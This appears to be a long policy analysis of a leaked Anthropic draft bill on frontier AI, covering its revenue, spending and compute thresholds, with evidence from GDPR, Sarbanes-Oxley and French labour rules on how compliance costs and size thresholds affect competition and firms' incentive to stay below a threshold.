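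The draft could even lower compliance costs for near-frontier developers. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft would override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. With the money test in place, a startup that trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP could lose its light duties in California, New York and Illinois without gaining any federal ones. Anthropic has since promised to rewrite the preemption clause.

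*Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) describes Anthropic as on the defensive. The critics who put it in that position mostly made a different accusation from Sacks's. Under the bill, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that a model's danger was foreseeable and imminent before it could block the model. Hashim and Mowshowitz see this requirement as Anthropic protecting itself from the government. That would also be self-interest, but it would help every covered developer and would not require any rival to leave.

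Huxiu's view is closer to Sacks's. It argues that established companies can adapt most cheaply, while later entrants must build safety teams, reporting systems and relationships with evaluators when they cross the threshold. It also expects Anthropic to use these requirements as a selling point in government tenders. A government buyer could require an independent evaluation from every bidder, including those exempt under the law's money test.

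### How startups could come under the rule later

Some well-funded startups, such as the three laboratories that each raised about $2 billion in 2025, could meet the spending test long before they had much revenue. A laboratory that spends $2 billion over three years averages $667 million a year and stays exempt. If it spends the same amount in 18 months, it averages $1.33 billion a year and comes under the rule once it trains a model above 10^25. A compliance cost of $5 million would then be less than 0.4% of its yearly spending.

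A developer just above the spending line could easily avoid the rule. If it planned to spend $1.02 billion, cutting its research spending by 2% would also save it the cost of compliance. Staying below a revenue line is less attractive, because a company that turns away customers loses income. Laboratories whose budgets double every year would gain little from cutting research, since they would cross the spending line soon afterwards.

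Anthropic would adjust the $500 million revenue threshold for inflation, but not the $1 billion spending threshold. If prices rose by 3% a year, the spending threshold would be worth about $744 million in today's money after ten years. The adjustment to the revenue threshold is small compared with the growth of a successful startup. At the same inflation rate, that threshold would reach $580 million after five years, while a company that started with $80 million in revenue and grew by 50% a year would have $608 million.

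The compute test will exclude fewer companies as training gets cheaper. Epoch AI concludes that regulators using compute thresholds must either cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time. A money test can instead keep the number of covered developers low while the number of large models grows. Even a compute test alone would cover far fewer companies than "most of Silicon Valley" in the next few years. Kumar and Manning's median forecast, combined with the ratio assumed earlier, implied about 60 covered developers worldwide at the end of 2028.

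Lawmakers could also change the rule. Anthropic wants a government agency to review the criteria at least once a year, and says a capability threshold may make sense if dangerous models come to need less compute. It does not say whether that threshold would replace only the compute threshold, leaving small startups exempt under the financial test, or apply on its own, which would cover a small company with one dangerous model.

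The draft bill is more rigid in other respects. Hashim reports that it would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could strengthen those parts. If the bill's scope were equally rigid, officials could not extend the duties to startups, but they also could not raise an outdated compute threshold.

Investors may allow for the risk of expansion before it happens. Suppose compliance costs $5 million a year and investors discount future costs at 10%. Paying that sum forever has a present value of $50 million, or about $37.6 million if the payments start in three years. If investors see a one-in-ten chance that Congress will drop the money test by then, the expected cost today is

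0.1 × $37.6 million ≈ $3.8 million

That is 0.4% of the value of a startup worth $1 billion and 7.5% of one worth $50 million. The calculation overstates the loss, because many startups will close or stop training large models. Still, it shows how an exemption that investors distrust can lower the value of companies that have no duties yet. The worry has some basis, because California's November recommendations would set baseline standards for "all AI companies". But any frontier law carries the same risk, including one that starts at 10^27.

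### What Anthropic's own training runs reveal

Sacks's ratio assumes that leading models use about 10^27 FLOP. Four days after the November remarks, Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models of 2026, including some at the frontier, used less than 10^26, which fits poorly with that assumption. Those models used less than ten times as much compute as Anthropic's proposed line of 10^25.

| Model | Training compute | Multiple of 10^25 |
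|---|---|---|
| Leading model, according to Sacks | About 10^27 | 100 |
| Grok-3, Epoch's estimate | 4.6 × 10^26 | 46 |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | Under 10^26 | Under 10 |
| Meta's largest Llama 3 model | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.8 |
| Mistral Large 2, Epoch's estimate | 2.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 |

Sacks could be right about the largest training runs, since some lab may well have trained a model with 10^27 FLOP. But compute is a poor measure of how far a startup is from the frontier.

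The disclosure also weakens the case for raising the compute threshold to spare small developers. A 10^26 threshold could cover a struggling startup with inefficient methods but miss a leading laboratory. A 10^27 threshold would exclude every model on Epoch's list up to mid-2025. Lawmakers who want to limit the law to what Sacks calls true frontier companies would do better to keep the low compute threshold and rely on the money test.

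Anthropic probably would not have proposed this rule if it wanted to exempt itself. It easily passes the revenue test, and its models almost certainly pass 10^25. Kaplan says that public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high, but Epoch's estimate for Claude Opus 4 is above 10^26 and would have to be more than ten times too high for that model to fall below the proposed line. Anthropic would have had some chance of escaping the rule if it had copied California's 10^26 threshold, which Kaplan says most of its 2026 models did not reach, although a single model above that threshold would still have made it a frontier developer.

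The proposal can also be read more suspiciously, as a way to regulate Anthropic's competitors. Anthropic knew how much a developer could do with less than 10^26 FLOP, so it also knew that California's threshold could miss its most efficient competitors. A lower threshold would cover them, but because of the money test, only those with large sales or budgets. Covering them would remove an advantage they have over Anthropic but do little to force them out of the market, and it would also close a real gap in safety.

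A low compute threshold can work well as a first filter. *Training Compute Thresholds (2024)* recommends using compute to identify models that warrant notification and further testing, then using the test results to decide which precautions to require. Applied to Anthropic's proposal, this could mean requiring every developer above 10^25 to notify the regulator, but requiring evaluations and audits only from those that also exceed the financial threshold. The notice might cost a startup a few thousand dollars, and the regulator would at least know that the model existed.

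Kaplan's article is mainly about another measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that laboratories use it to help decide when to slow down. Pretraining loss would have an obvious weakness as a legal threshold because it leaves out the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in what they can do.

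### Using a company's spending as the trigger

A paper published by the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, argues that frontier regulation should rely less on the features of individual models and apply to companies based on characteristics such as yearly spending on AI research or computing. Under this approach, many of the rules would also address how a developer works rather than each model it produces. Anthropic's proposal combines company-level tests with a compute threshold.

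Kaplan's disclosure strengthens the case for such a trigger. The compute count leaves out failed experiments, purchased data and researchers' salaries, but a research budget includes them. A developer that learns to train the same model with a tenth of the compute may drop below a FLOP threshold, but it will probably spend the savings on more research.

Much depends on how the law counts that spending. Suppose two laboratories use identical chips and each pays its researchers $300 million a year. One bought its chips for $1.5 billion and expects them to last five years. The other rents the same computing power for $800 million a year.

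| | Computing counted | Salaries | Total research spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner, price spread over five years | $300 million | $300 million | $600 million |
| Owner, full price counted in the year of purchase | $1.5 billion | $300 million | $1.8 billion |
| Renter | $800 million | $300 million | $1.1 billion |

If the law lets owners spread the price of their chips over several years, the renter passes the $1 billion threshold and the owner does not. Startups usually rent and the largest companies often own their data centres, so an ordinary accounting rule could bias the test against smaller developers. If the law instead counts the full price at once, the owner would be covered in the first year but not the second. Lawmakers could avoid both problems by valuing all computing at a standard rental price, whoever owns the chips.

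They would also have to define AI research. Nvidia trains large models and spends far more than $1 billion a year on research, but much of that goes into designing chips. If chip design counts, Huxiu's list of five covered companies is too short. A laboratory that trains models and serves customers on the same machines could also lower its research total by assigning more of the cost to serving customers.

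Joint ventures make it harder to say whose spending counts. If two companies each put $600 million a year into a jointly owned laboratory, the laboratory spends $1.2 billion and meets the spending threshold. If they instead keep separate research teams and train a shared model under a contract, each spends only $600 million and neither meets it. Anthropic's scope clause does not mention affiliates, so a group could try to put its training in one subsidiary and its sales in another. The first would then have too little revenue to be covered, and the second would train no models. California's affiliate rule would stop that, but it depends on control, and two equal partners in a venture may each deny having control.

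Large companies with small AI units pose the opposite problem. A carmaker might spend $1.2 billion a year on driver-assistance software and train one modest language model for its dashboards. A pure spending trigger would cover the carmaker even if it trained no language model. Anthropic's compute test would exempt it in that case, but would cover it if training the model took 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. A technology company with $100 billion in sales, however, could stay exempt while running an AI unit that spent $300 million a year, earned $100 million and trained a much more capable model.

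California avoids the second result by counting all of a company's revenue. Anthropic's proposal would count only revenue derived from AI, so someone has to decide how much of a bundled product's revenue comes from AI. If an office software company sells $10 billion in subscriptions that include an AI assistant, attributing 4% of the price to the assistant gives $400 million in AI revenue, and attributing 6% gives $600 million. A startup that sells only access to its model would have to count all of its revenue.

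## What fixed compliance costs and size thresholds did in other industries

California's frontier AI law has applied for less than a year, and the European Commission gained its enforcement powers only in August 2026, so nobody can yet measure how such laws affect competition. Researchers have had longer to study three other sets of rules. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) imposes its main duties on companies of every size. The American accounting law Sarbanes-Oxley exempted companies with less than $75 million in publicly held shares from its most expensive audit. Many French labour rules begin at 50 employees.

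### Web vendors after the GDPR

The GDPR, which took effect on 25 May 2018, restricts the use of personal data and allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide revenue or €20 million, whichever is higher. Most websites share personal data with outside vendors that place advertisements, count visitors or host videos. *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) recorded which vendors more than 27,000 popular websites used. The study scanned each site 14 times between late May and early December 2018, through a connection that appeared to be in France. The average site had 14.5 vendors just before the law took effect and 12.4 a week later.

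Websites mostly kept the big vendors and dropped small ones. The study measures concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage market shares. A market of 100 equal firms scores 100 and a monopoly scores 10,000. Within a week, the index rose 17% for all vendors, from 146 to 171, and 25% for advertising vendors. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor, and then dropped one, kept Google 98.9% of the time. Without Google and Facebook, the index would have fallen by 6%.

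Both companies also lost customers, but fewer than their competitors did. Facebook, for example, fell from 49.8% of the websites to 45%. In the earlier market example, the incumbents sold more after the weaker rival left. That did not happen here in the first week.

The study has no control group, because the GDPR covers any site that targets Europeans and many sites changed their practices for everyone. Johnson and colleagues could only compare results before and after the deadline, and they had only one scan from before. But about three-quarters of the drop in vendors came within days of the deadline, which is hard to attribute to anything else. The later results are less clear. By the end of 2018, vendor numbers and overall concentration had returned to their starting levels, although advertising was still 6% more concentrated. Regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end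 of 2020, so websites may have decided it was safe to add vendors again, or new products may have attracted them, or both.

The concentration came from websites' choice of vendors rather than from small vendors going bankrupt under a fixed cost, at least within a week. A website is liable for what its vendors do with personal data, and Johnson and colleagues suggest that it may prefer a large vendor with a better product or better compliance. They also checked whether visitors' consent choices were responsible, and found a similar rise in concentration at sites with and without consent tools.

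This finding probably also applies to frontier AI, where business customers may want safety documents and audits from exempt suppliers too. An exemption does not reassure those customers and could even make a startup look riskier. The rebound suggests that the effect may fade if regulators do little, which is quite possible in the EU because its AI enforcement team is small.

After the GDPR took effect, sites with a small share of European visitors cut about twice as many vendors as sites with mostly European visitors. Johnson and colleagues suspect that this is because the maximum fine depends on worldwide revenue. A company with $1 billion in worldwide revenue risks a fine of up to $40 million, which is 80% of its European revenue if Europe brings in 5% of the total, but only 4.4% if Europe brings in 90%. The AI Act's fines for model providers can also depend on worldwide turnover, so a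 foreign near-frontier developer with few European customers has a similar reason to be cautious or to leave the European market.

### Apps that left and apps that never appeared

The GDPR seems to have done much more damage in the market for mobile apps, if the best-known study is right. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About 100,000 apps left the store each quarter before the law, and 600,000 left in the quarter it took effect. About a third of all apps disappeared around that time, and the number of new ones fell by 47%.

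The study's weakness is again that it has no control group. Janßen and colleagues compared developers in the EU with developers in six countries outside it, including Japan and India. In the year after the GDPR took effect, 42.1% of the EU developers' apps left the store, against 37.7% to 50% in the other countries. They concluded that the GDPR had affected apps everywhere, but a different cause could have produced the same numbers.

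A response from the University of Oxford (2022) argues that Google caused the drop in apps. Google started its first big clear-out of outdated apps in 2018, and its store lost more than 116,000 apps on a single day in March, almost two months before the GDPR applied. Apple's store, which had always removed outdated apps, saw no comparable drop. Janßen and colleagues had considered Google's policies and thought the timing didn't fit, but they did not account for this clear-out. They also pointed out that apps asking for sensitive data were about twice as likely to leave, but this doesn't settle the cause, because Google was also removing apps that mishandled such data.

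The fall in new apps is harder to blame on Google, because by late 2018 new apps were arriving at about half the earlier rate in Apple's store too. A general slowdown in the app business could explain this, but a survey of 650 German developers suggests that the law played some part. One in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. So the GDPR probably discouraged new apps, but the claim that it drove out a third of existing ones looks much too strong.

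The apps that left around the GDPR deadline had only about 3% of all usage, so users lost little when they went. The fall in new apps could do more harm because nobody knows in advance which will succeed. If success were completely predictable, a higher cost would stop only the apps that few people wanted. If it were completely unpredictable, 47% fewer new apps would mean 47% fewer successful ones. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%, much closer to the second case. On this basis, Janßen and colleagues estimate that the law will eventually reduce users' benefit from apps by about a third. That figure attributes the whole fall in new apps to the GDPR, so it is better read as an upper limit.

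Compliance costs are unlikely to reduce entry into frontier AI by anything like 47%. A small app can cost a few thousand dollars to build, so a lawyer's bill may double the cost of launching it. The $5 million assumed earlier for a frontier developer's yearly compliance adds less than 5% to the cost of one training run at California's threshold. The point about unpredictability still applies. If compliance costs discourage one would-be developer in twenty, and nobody can tell which of the twenty would have succeeded, the public loses one success in twenty on average. Because frontier AI has so few entrants, the public would usually lose nothing but would occasionally lose a developer as important as DeepSeek.

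### Sarbanes-Oxley's $75 million line

Sarbanes-Oxley is the closest of the three cases to an audit of AI developers. Under section 404 of the 2002 law, managers must assess their company's internal controls (the procedures that prevent errors and fraud in its accounts), and an outside auditor must check the assessment. In Illinois's audit of AI developers, the auditor similarly checks whether a company follows its own procedures. Larger companies had to comply with section 404 from late 2004, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) repeatedly postponed the deadline for companies whose public float, the market value of shares held by outsiders, was below $75 million.

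Iliev (2010), in *The effect of SOX section 404*, used this delay as a natural experiment by comparing companies that could wait with similar ones that had to comply. The law made companies report their earnings more conservatively, which was one of its aims, but it also imposed real costs and on balance reduced the market value of small companies. Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2008), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, report that an earlier draft of this research found that small companies' audit fees doubled in their first year of compliance.

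Some companies seem to have held down their float in 2004 to avoid the rule, which weakens the comparison, as Iliev also noticed. If the companies with the most to lose stayed below the threshold, those above it were the ones that could comply most cheaply, and the study would understate the cost for a typical small company.

First-year costs may also be higher than later ones. Few auditors knew how to do the new work at first, and small companies had to compete with large ones for their time. Much later, GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the median audit fee at 96 companies that had outgrown the exemption rose by $219,000, or 13%, in the year they lost it and then levelled off. The sample was not representative, and the increase isn't directly comparable with the earlier first-year costs, because exempt companies were by then already assessing their own controls and only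 the auditor's check was new. But frontier developers now face a similarly young market with few qualified auditors, so the first AI audits could cost far more than later ones.

RAND's *Do Benefits of Sarbanes-Oxley Justify the Costs?* reproduces figures on how audit fees varied with company size.

**Median audit fees as a share of revenue**

| Company's market value | 2003 | 2004, no internal-control report | 2004, with internal-control report |
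|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $75 million | 0.64% | 0.79% | 1.14% |
| $250 million to $500 million | 0.18% | 0.26% | 0.40% |
| Over $1 billion | 0.07% | 0.07% | 0.13% |

Audits were already about nine times as heavy for the smallest companies as for the largest in 2003, and the ratio was about the same for companies that filed the new report in 2004. What grew was the gap in percentage points. In 2004, the smallest companies that filed a report paid 0.35 points more than those that did not, while the largest paid 0.06 points more. (These are differences between groups of companies, so they need not all be due to the report.)

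That is nearly a sixfold difference in burden. If the extra cost were entirely fixed, the burden would differ by as much as revenue does, and revenue must differ by far more than sixfold between companies worth under $75 million and companies worth over $1 billion. So a large part of the audit cost grew with company size, presumably because an auditor has more to examine at a bigger company. Audit costs should grow with size for AI developers too. In the earlier illustrations, every developer pays $1 million for an audit, which probably makes audits look more unfair to smaller developers than they would be.

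### Companies that stayed small

Gao and colleagues asked whether companies deliberately stayed under the $75 million line. They collected 6,946 yearly observations of companies worth up to $150 million, from 1999 to 2001 and from 2003 to 2005. Their comparison group was companies already above the line, which had little reason to hold down their float because they could not regain the exemption until it fell well below the line.

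The calculation compares how likely companies below and above the line were, in each period, to be below it a year later, and then measures how much that gap changed between the two periods. Exempt companies became 8.5 percentage points more likely to stay small once the exemption existed. They invested less, paid more cash to shareholders and reduced the number of shares in outsiders' hands. They also released more bad news and reported lower earnings in their second quarter. The SEC measured float on the last business day of that quarter, so a low share price on that one day was enough to keep a company below the line. *A study of firms surrounding the threshold of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404 Compliance* found similar temporary dips, more often at companies with powerful chief executives.

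The main weakness of Gao and colleagues' study is that its two groups were not very alike. In the later period, the median company in the comparison group had almost twice the sales of the median exempt company. The stock market also fell sharply between the two periods, which could have affected the groups differently. Gao and colleagues also could not determine whether managers were saving their shareholders money or protecting themselves from scrutiny. In any case, bunching just below $75 million was modest and had almost vanished by 2010.

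Revenue thresholds for AI developers should produce even less avoidance. A company worth $70 million in 2004 might stay near the threshold for years, so it had some reason to try to stay below it. A successful AI developer can pass $500 million in revenue within months, and its investors would lose far more from slower growth than they would save on compliance. California also measures revenue over a full calendar year, which is harder to manipulate than a share price on one day.

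Anthropic's proposed $1 billion threshold for research spending is more vulnerable to avoidance, because cutting research would directly lower the measured figure. Small companies cut their investment even when the threshold measured only the value of their shares.

### France's fiftieth employee

French companies that reach 50 employees must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, share profits with staff and follow a stricter procedure for large layoffs. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen studied the effect of these rules using data on French firms from 1995 to 2007. The number of firms normally falls smoothly as size increases, but in France it drops sharply at 50 employees, with more than twice as many manufacturing firms at 49 employees as at 50.

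There was no comparison group of French firms outside the rules, so the three economists built a model in which better managers run larger firms. They used it to work out what the distribution of firm sizes would look like without the rules, then calculated how costly the rules would have to be to produce the actual distribution. They estimated that the cost was equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour.

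The extra cost of 2.3% of pay applies to all of a firm's workers as soon as it hires the fiftieth. That adds up to 50 × 2.3%, or 115% of one worker's pay, so hiring the fiftieth employee costs as much as 2.15 ordinary ones. A firm that would otherwise employ 52 people may well stop at 49.

The rules cost France an estimated 3.4% of its output, largely because wages did not fall enough to offset the cost and unemployment rose. This estimate depends heavily on the model and on how flexible it assumes wages are. Some of the bunching below the threshold may also be misreporting, since a firm with 52 employees can report 49.

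We can learn little about frontier AI from the loss of output. The French rules act like a variable cost, so even a firm with 500 employees hires fewer people than it otherwise would. A fixed compliance cost, by contrast, does not discourage a developer from growing once it has crossed the threshold. Frontier AI laws also cover perhaps a dozen companies, not a large part of a country's workforce. The French bunching is more relevant because it shows how precisely firms can respond to a threshold when they control the quantity the law measures.

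### Why mid-sized firms can bear the most

Trebbi and Zhang's finding that compliance takes the largest share of payroll at around 500 employees fits both the American and the French evidence. According to a brief on the research from the Cato Institute, a think tank that generally opposes regulation, Trebbi, Zhang and their co-author Michael Simkovic identified which tasks in each occupation relate to regulation and combined this with a wage survey of about 1.2 million workplaces from 2002 to 2014. The average firm spent between 1.3% and 3.3% of its payroll on such tasks, depending on how broadly the economists defined them. The share was 47% higher at mid-sized firms than at the smallest and 18% higher than at the largest.

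The researchers found evidence for the two explanations of this hump given earlier, exemptions for small firms and specialist staff at large ones, but no sign that tougher enforcement against mid-sized firms caused it. Their measure excludes outside lawyers and auditors. It also does not separate the cost of setting up a compliance system, which could burden new firms most.

Trebbi and colleagues' result is about shares of payroll, and costs per employee can show a different pattern. Singla (2023), in *Regulatory Costs and Market Power*, used machine learning to extract regulators' cost estimates from American federal rules issued between 1970 and 2018. These came to $9,093 per employee at small firms and $5,246 at large ones. Singla's figures are forecasts that include equipment such as pollution controls, while Trebbi and colleagues counted the pay of people doing compliance work.

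Singla also compared small and large firms in the same industry, state and year. When regulatory costs doubled, employment rose by 1.4% at large firms and fell by 1.5% at small ones. Rules that agencies proposed but never adopted had no effect on concentration, which makes it more likely that the adopted rules caused the change. The study's main weakness is its reliance on official forecasts, which can be badly wrong. The direction of the effect matches the theory of raising rivals' costs, but the effect is small for a doubling of costs.

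Regulation does not always favour large firms. Small shops wanted the Robinson-Patman Act, a 1936 law on price discrimination, to protect them from chain stores. Bradford cites research that found the law hurt the larger grocery chains more. Fees and audits that apply only to the largest AI developers could work the same way.

Payroll gives a rough check on the compliance costs assumed earlier. Suppose a near-frontier developer has a payroll of $120 million, or $400,000 for each of its 300 employees. At the average American rates, it would spend $1.6 million to $4 million a year complying with all regulation, including tax. Another $5 million for a frontier law would more than double that. The burden would be real, though payroll is a poor measure of size for a company whose largest expense is computing.

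The hump itself should appear in frontier AI, but just above whatever threshold lawmakers choose, not at a particular number of employees.

### Bunching below a compute threshold

A French firm with 50 employees can change its headcount only in steps of one person, or 2%, while a developer can stop a training run at almost any point. Stopping a bit early also loses the developer little, because the savings on computing offset some of the loss in quality.

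A simple model shows how little. Suppose each doubling of training compute is worth the same amount to a developer, which keeps adding compute until a little more would cost as much as it is worth. Let K be the cost of a run exactly at the threshold, and let the developer's ideal run be C times as large. Stopping at the threshold then costs it

K × [C × ln C − (C − 1)]

The first term in the brackets is the value the developer gives up, and the second is the spending on computing it saves. For an ideal run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, with K at $112 million, the developer gives up $24.5 million in value and saves $22.4 million on computing, so its net loss is only $2.1 million.

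**Loss from stopping at the threshold**

| Ideal run, as a multiple of the threshold | EU, 10^25 FLOP | California, 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | $0.05 million | $0.5 million |
| 1.2 | $0.2 million | $2.1 million |
| 1.5 | $1.2 million | $12 million |
| 2 | $4.3 million | $43 million |

If crossing the EU's threshold cost about $1 million, roughly the Future Society's estimate for a model of that size, a developer would stop training below the threshold if its ideal run was less than about one and a half times the threshold. At $5 million, it would stop below the threshold even if its ideal run was twice the threshold. On these assumptions, bunching could be much stronger in compute than in revenue.

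The incentive to keep training runs below the compute threshold should be stronger in the EU than in California. A startup that crosses California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP takes on only the lighter duties, so it would save almost nothing by staying below it. A large company would save more, but only if it kept every model below the threshold, because a single model above it makes the company a large frontier developer. In the EU, the full duties begin at 10^25 FLOP for everyone, and the companies whose ideal training runs are near that figure are mostly near-frontier developers.

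In the economic model, a small drop in quality lowers a product's value only slightly. That may be wrong for a company trying to build the best AI model in the world, since customers may pay a lot for the best and much less for the second best. Such a company would not stay below a threshold to save $5 million. The EU also weakens the incentive to stay below its threshold by letting the Commission designate capable models that fall under it, so a developer that stops at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP might still have to comply.

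It is very hard to tell whether developers are already doing this. French researchers could count thousands of firms, but only a few dozen models are near either threshold, and outside estimates of their compute are too rough to show any bunching. Epoch estimates that Mistral Large and Zhipu's GLM-4 are just above the EU's threshold, which would suggest that their developers weren't avoiding the rules, but both companies trained them before the duties applied. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP, but that is not good evidence of avoidance, since the company already does most of what California requires and has proposed a lower threshold that would cover it.

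Regulators could detect bunching below a compute threshold more easily than researchers could, by asking developers how much compute each large training run used and counting the runs that fall just under it. The European Commission can request information only about models the AI Act already covers, but these include general-purpose models well below 10^25 FLOP, so its requests could cover any bunching just under that threshold.
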